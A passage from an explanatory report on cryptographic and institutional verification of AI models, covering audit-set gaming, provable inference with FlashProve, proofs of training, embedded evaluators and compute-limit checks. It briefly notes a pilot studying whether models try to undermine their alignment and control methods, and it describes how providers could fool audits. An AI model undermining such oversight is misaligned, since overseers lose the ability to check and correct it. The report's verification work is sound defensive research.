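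### Passing the audit and failing in use

Even if the data is genuine and the provider deploys the committed model, an audit of the model's behaviour can mislead, because the proof covers only the test cases in the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (USENIX Security 2026) examines this gap. Its running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and has to show an auditor that its model is accurate.

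Write h for the model and f for the test it has to pass, such as an accuracy of at least 95%. Most schemes prove this statement about one particular audit set:

f(h, audit set) = 1

The auditor wants to know something stronger, namely that the model would probably pass on new cases drawn from the same population:

Pr[f(h, fresh set) = 1] > p

Here p is the required probability. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof guarantees only the first statement. The second usually follows if the model was chosen honestly and the audit set is large and random. It no longer follows if the provider knew the audit set before committing to its model, because the provider could then have prepared the model for exactly those cases.

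In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit set but scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. In others, a model treated men and women almost identically on the audit set and almost as unequally as possible elsewhere. A dishonest provider could cheat even when it knew only a small part of the audit set. A proof of training did not prevent this, because the provider had trained the model correctly on data it chose. Two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data also failed to detect the manipulation.

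Most of these experiments used decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is weaker. On US employment data, neural networks averaged 88.82% on the audit set and 69.83% on fresh data. The gap is still large, but such a model would fail an audit that required 95%.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. One of the six is Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies fair decision trees and assumes that the provider commits to its real training data. They did not examine ZkAudit, but they did examine its 2022 predecessor, which passes because the customer commits to a test set but reveals it only after the provider has committed to the model.

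ZkAudit follows a similar order, since the provider publishes its commitments before the auditor sends F. An auditor who builds F around new test cases is therefore well protected. But the protocol doesn't require new cases, and an auditor who used a public benchmark would be exposed to the problem Luck and colleagues describe.

Most questions about the training set don't depend on who chose the test cases or when. The copyright audit checks every committed image, so the auditor doesn't have to generalize from a sample. A valid proof shows whether any of those images crosses the agreed threshold, and the remaining doubts are about the threshold and the origin of the data. The censorship and counterfactual audits examine the model's behaviour, so it matters a great deal who chose their test cases and when.

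Certificates of differential privacy are an exception. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, usually by adding noise during training. A provider can prove that it followed such a procedure, but the privacy guarantee also depends on assumptions about the training data that the proof doesn't check. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, so the provider can prove that every record came from a different person. They leave an efficient and secure design to future work.

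### Testing on data the provider has not seen

For accuracy and fairness, Luck and colleagues propose a protocol template that fixes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh test set and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model passes on this test set.

A model that passes an audit will provably also perform acceptably on the wider population, apart from a small margin and a small probability of error. The proof for accuracy uses Hoeffding's inequality, as the censorship audit does. Suppose a model is allowed an error rate of at most t. The auditor adds a margin ε for sampling error and passes the model if its error rate on the test set is at most t + ε. A model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2ε then passes with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of test examples.

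With 10,000 test cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is below 0.1%. If the permitted error is 5%, the auditor passes any model with a measured error of up to 7% and can be confident that the true error is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. For fairness between two groups, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the smaller group, so a test set with few members of a minority gives a weak guarantee even if the set is large overall.

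The template works only if the auditor can draw cases from the population the model will serve. For medical images or insurance claims, that can be difficult and expensive. The provider also sees the test set during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse it for the provider's next model. Luck and colleagues list three ways to deal with this: collecting new data for each audit, hiding the test set with multi-party computation, or auditing continuously on users' own data.

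*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) takes the last approach with a system called OATH. For the audit, customers supply commitments to their queries and the answers they received, and the provider later proves that its answers were fair and came from the certified model. This also detects a provider that swaps models after certification. However, the evidence is available only once the model is making decisions about people. Luck and colleagues also note that OATH assumes the provider, customers and auditor do not collude.

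*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole fairness audit to before deployment and involves no real users. Three of the five researchers also worked on the study of the nine schemes. In AudiFair, the provider commits to its model, and the test data comes from a transparent process that uses coin tossing, a cryptographic method for producing random values that neither side controls. This also protects the provider, since a hostile auditor can't assemble an unrepresentative test set to make the model fail. For XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, a proof for a model with 100 trees and 10,000 test cases took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to check. Each test case had only 10 features, compared with about 150,000 values in one of the colour images in ZkAudit's main timing experiments.

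## Whether such proofs can serve the oversight of frontier AI

The models in ZkAudit's experiments had a few million weights at most. Frontier models, the most capable ones and the main concern of regulators and safety researchers, can have hundreds of billions. Proofs of inference have now been produced for models of that size, but proofs of training are still limited to far smaller ones.

### Proving what a large model answered

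Kang's research group kept working on proofs of inference after ZkAudit. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, broke neural networks into 20 basic operations, such as matrix multiplication and table lookup, and proved each with a method designed for it. Their software then folds the proofs of repeated operations into one, a technique that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had suggested for ZkAudit but not implemented. ZKTorch took 599 seconds to prove inference for GPT-2, a small language model, which was a sixth of the time an earlier system built on halo2 took on the same server.

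Proofs for larger language models remained slow. A proof for a single token (a word or part of one) took 44 minutes with LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. A proof for two tokens took 23 minutes with GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Proving time also depends on how many times a model applies its weights. A proof for a network for three-dimensional images took six and a half days, even though the network has only 19 million weights, because it applies them at about two million points.

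In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered a reply. With FlashProve, a provider commits to its weights and then proves that each reply came from them. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

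Anthropic's prototype FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one earlier system had produced a proof for the Maverick model, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

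Part of the speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so the prover handles about 17 billion weights per token rather than 400 billion. FlashProve also waits until replies are complete and proves them in batches, so its top speed comes with a delay. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports nearly four minutes for a batch of 24 requests. A single request runs at only 17 tokens a second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens.

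Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. Few providers would accept that overhead for every reply, but proving one randomly chosen reply in a thousand would add only about 7 to 9% to the total GPU time.

FlashProve can't yet handle requests of more than 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and conversations. The developers also generated proofs for a version of Maverick with weights rounded to 4 bits, while the ordinary inference they compared it with used 8-bit numbers. A provider would have to serve the same version that it proves, because a different number format can change the output.

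Software errors are another risk. The developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound and zero-knowledge and to write a slow reference verifier. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The prover has no machine-checked proof, and a mistake in it could leak information about the weights, though it couldn't make the reference verifier accept a false statement.

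Like the proofs that Kang and three co-authors proposed for Twitter, a FlashProve proof contains nothing about how the model was trained.

### Proving how a large model was trained

VeriLoRA comes closest to proving training at this scale. It covers LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take one chip almost three days. This may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run, but training a frontier model from scratch involves far more steps and updates every weight.

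Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a frontier training run with existing methods would make it about 500,000 times as expensive and reveal the model's architecture. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion.

One way around this is to leave the training run out of the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the provider commit to a finished language model, after which the auditor chooses test sequences and the provider proves the model's score on them. This is the order of events that Luck and colleagues recommend. The default score is the usual training loss:

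loss = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is about 1.02. A lower loss means better predictions.

In another kind of copyright audit, the provider can prove to the rightsholder the model's loss on a passage from the copyrighted work. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized the passage. The provider doesn't have to commit to its training data, so it can't hide the work by leaving it out of the commitment. But the evidence is indirect. A model may predict a passage well because the passage is full of stock phrases or because other documents quote it, and a model can train on a work without memorizing it.

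Liang and colleagues measured a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a sequence of 512 tokens. This is the sum of the times for the main operations, which they benchmarked separately, not the time for a complete audit. Despite its name, which stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", zkLLMPoT doesn't prove that the provider used any particular data or training procedure. The architecture is public, as in ZkAudit.

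Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the training run in the proof but check only random parts of it. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its chips hash intermediate results from every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes in a chain.
3. A device installed by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between the machines in the data center.
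4. The auditor picks steps at random. The trainer runs them again from stored weights and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

Without the device in step 3, a trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. Within each step, the proof also checks only a sample of the arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result comes from one row and one column, so the proof can check randomly chosen entries.

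The proof covers the floating-point calculations that the chips performed, whereas ZkAudit requires training in fixed-point arithmetic. The proof works only if the chips get exactly the same result when they repeat a step, which they normally don't. Floating-point results can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips have to follow a fixed order to avoid such differences, which slows them down.

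Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their changes would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. The design would also keep the architecture secret.

These figures are projections. Most of the added overhead comes from fixing the order of calculation, and the estimate for that part is based on a test with a model of 7 billion weights on eight chips, while the real Llama 3.1 run used 16,384. The projections also leave out the overhead of making the proofs. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or traffic between chips in the same machine. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, and developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.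 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems.

Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee than ZkAudit's unbroken chain of proofs. If a trainer falsifies a fraction f of the steps and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every false step is:

(1 − f)ᵏ

If one step in a hundred is false, 500 random checks will find at least one false step 99.3% of the time, but if only one in a million is false, that chance falls to 0.05%. A single false step can be enough to swap in different weights, so the auditor would also need a way to check that each step starts where the previous one ended.

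### The evaluators that AI companies chose

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues thought trusted third parties were rarely practical, but in late 2026 leading AI companies gave such parties access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of frontier models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. ZkAudit was meant to resolve this conflict between disclosure and secrecy without revealing the secrets, whereas Anthropic shows them to people it trusts.

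OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

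A person's main advantage over a proof is being able to look for problems nobody has defined yet. ZkAudit's auditor has to write the question as a function of the data and weights, and many safety questions don't have that form. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

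An audit with ZkAudit could examine earlier versions of a model if the provider committed to them during training, but it wouldn't show how employees responded to a warning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them, including when OpenAI's own staff use the models.

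The public, however, has to take the evaluators' word for much of what they find. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

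Proofs have an advantage here because anyone can check them without seeing the secrets. A company could commit to its internal records and prove a figure calculated from them, such as the share of tasks that its AI agents completed. This would help less with the evidence in METR's report, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and a proof can only confirm the calculation, not how to interpret the result. A proof also can't show that the records were complete.

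The company also controls how much an evaluator sees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine. A model provider using ZkAudit has similar control because it can refuse to answer a question.

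Proofs can also complement evaluators' tests. With a system like FlashProve, the company could prove that it serves customers the same model that the evaluators tested.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed three main technical alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs at a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development. The research organization FAR.AI, which hosted the workshop with the Center for AI Safety, summarized the discussions in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

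Confidential computing uses secure hardware that keeps its data encrypted, as in Schnabl and colleagues' attestable audits. Recomputation means rerunning the model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. Physical sensors measure signals such as a data center's power use, from which an inspector can infer roughly what kind of work the chips are doing.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Main weakness |
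|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | High computing cost |
| Confidential computing | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and their handling of its keys | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Recomputation | The records of inputs and outputs, and whoever reruns the model | Outputs that vary between runs |
| Physical sensors | The sensors and their installation | Imprecise readings |
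| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' skill and independence | Limited access and redactions |

Rerunning a model takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, but whoever reruns it needs its weights. The provider therefore has to either trust that party with the weights or have the work done inside secure hardware, an approach called confidential computing. Current versions generally can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

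The right choice depends on who might cheat. A customer who suspects a routing service of substituting a cheaper model can reasonably trust the chip's manufacturer. A government checking on a rival state probably can't, since the rival controls the data center and may have the resources to break into the chips. Physical sensor readings are harder to fake from inside the data center, and their imprecision limits what they can reveal about trade secrets. Both sides would still want to inspect the sensors' design.

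Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in other people, but this advantage shrinks as the proofs scale up. The method of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires a device on the trainer's network. In the cheaper version, the trainer can install a network card in existing machines, but the auditor then has to trust the card's manufacturer and software.

### Compute limits and international agreements

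Regulators need evidence of how a model was trained because some of their rules depend on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than about 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both rules relied on developers to report their own figures, and a regulator can't determine the amount of computation from a finished model.

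A proof of training could replace the developer's word. The architecture, the amount of data and the number of steps determine how much computation a run requires, so a proof that covers all three can also cover the total computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a trainer commit to a computation limit in advance and prove throughout the run that it has stayed below that limit. The regulator would learn that the trainer had kept to the limit without learning the architecture or the data.

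International agreements would increase demand for such proofs. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said it would be better for developers to slow down together, and OpenAI has written that coordination at critical moments could be beneficial. No company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on in secret. Anthropic presents FlashProve partly as a tool for verifying a slowdown, since a regulator could use it to confirm that a provider's chips were serving approved models rather than training new ones.

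Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification methods must exist before negotiations begin. They point to the inspections that support the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no verification system since it came into force in 1975. These examples support the need for verification better than they support the timing, because governments can sign an agreement first and strengthen the checks later. Nuclear inspectors gained the power to take environmental samples only under a 1997 addition to the safeguards, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer added its procedure for dealing with violations in 1992, five years after countries agreed on the treaty.

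A proof about one training run also can't show that a trainer has obeyed a compute limit overall. The trainer could prove that its declared run stayed below the limit while conducting another run elsewhere, or continue training the declared model afterwards. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know where the large data centers are and account for what their chips are doing. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND outlined one approach, in which a data center proves what its chips hold in memory or that the memory has been erased. Inspectors could use this evidence to narrow down what else the chips might be running, without replacing the hardware.
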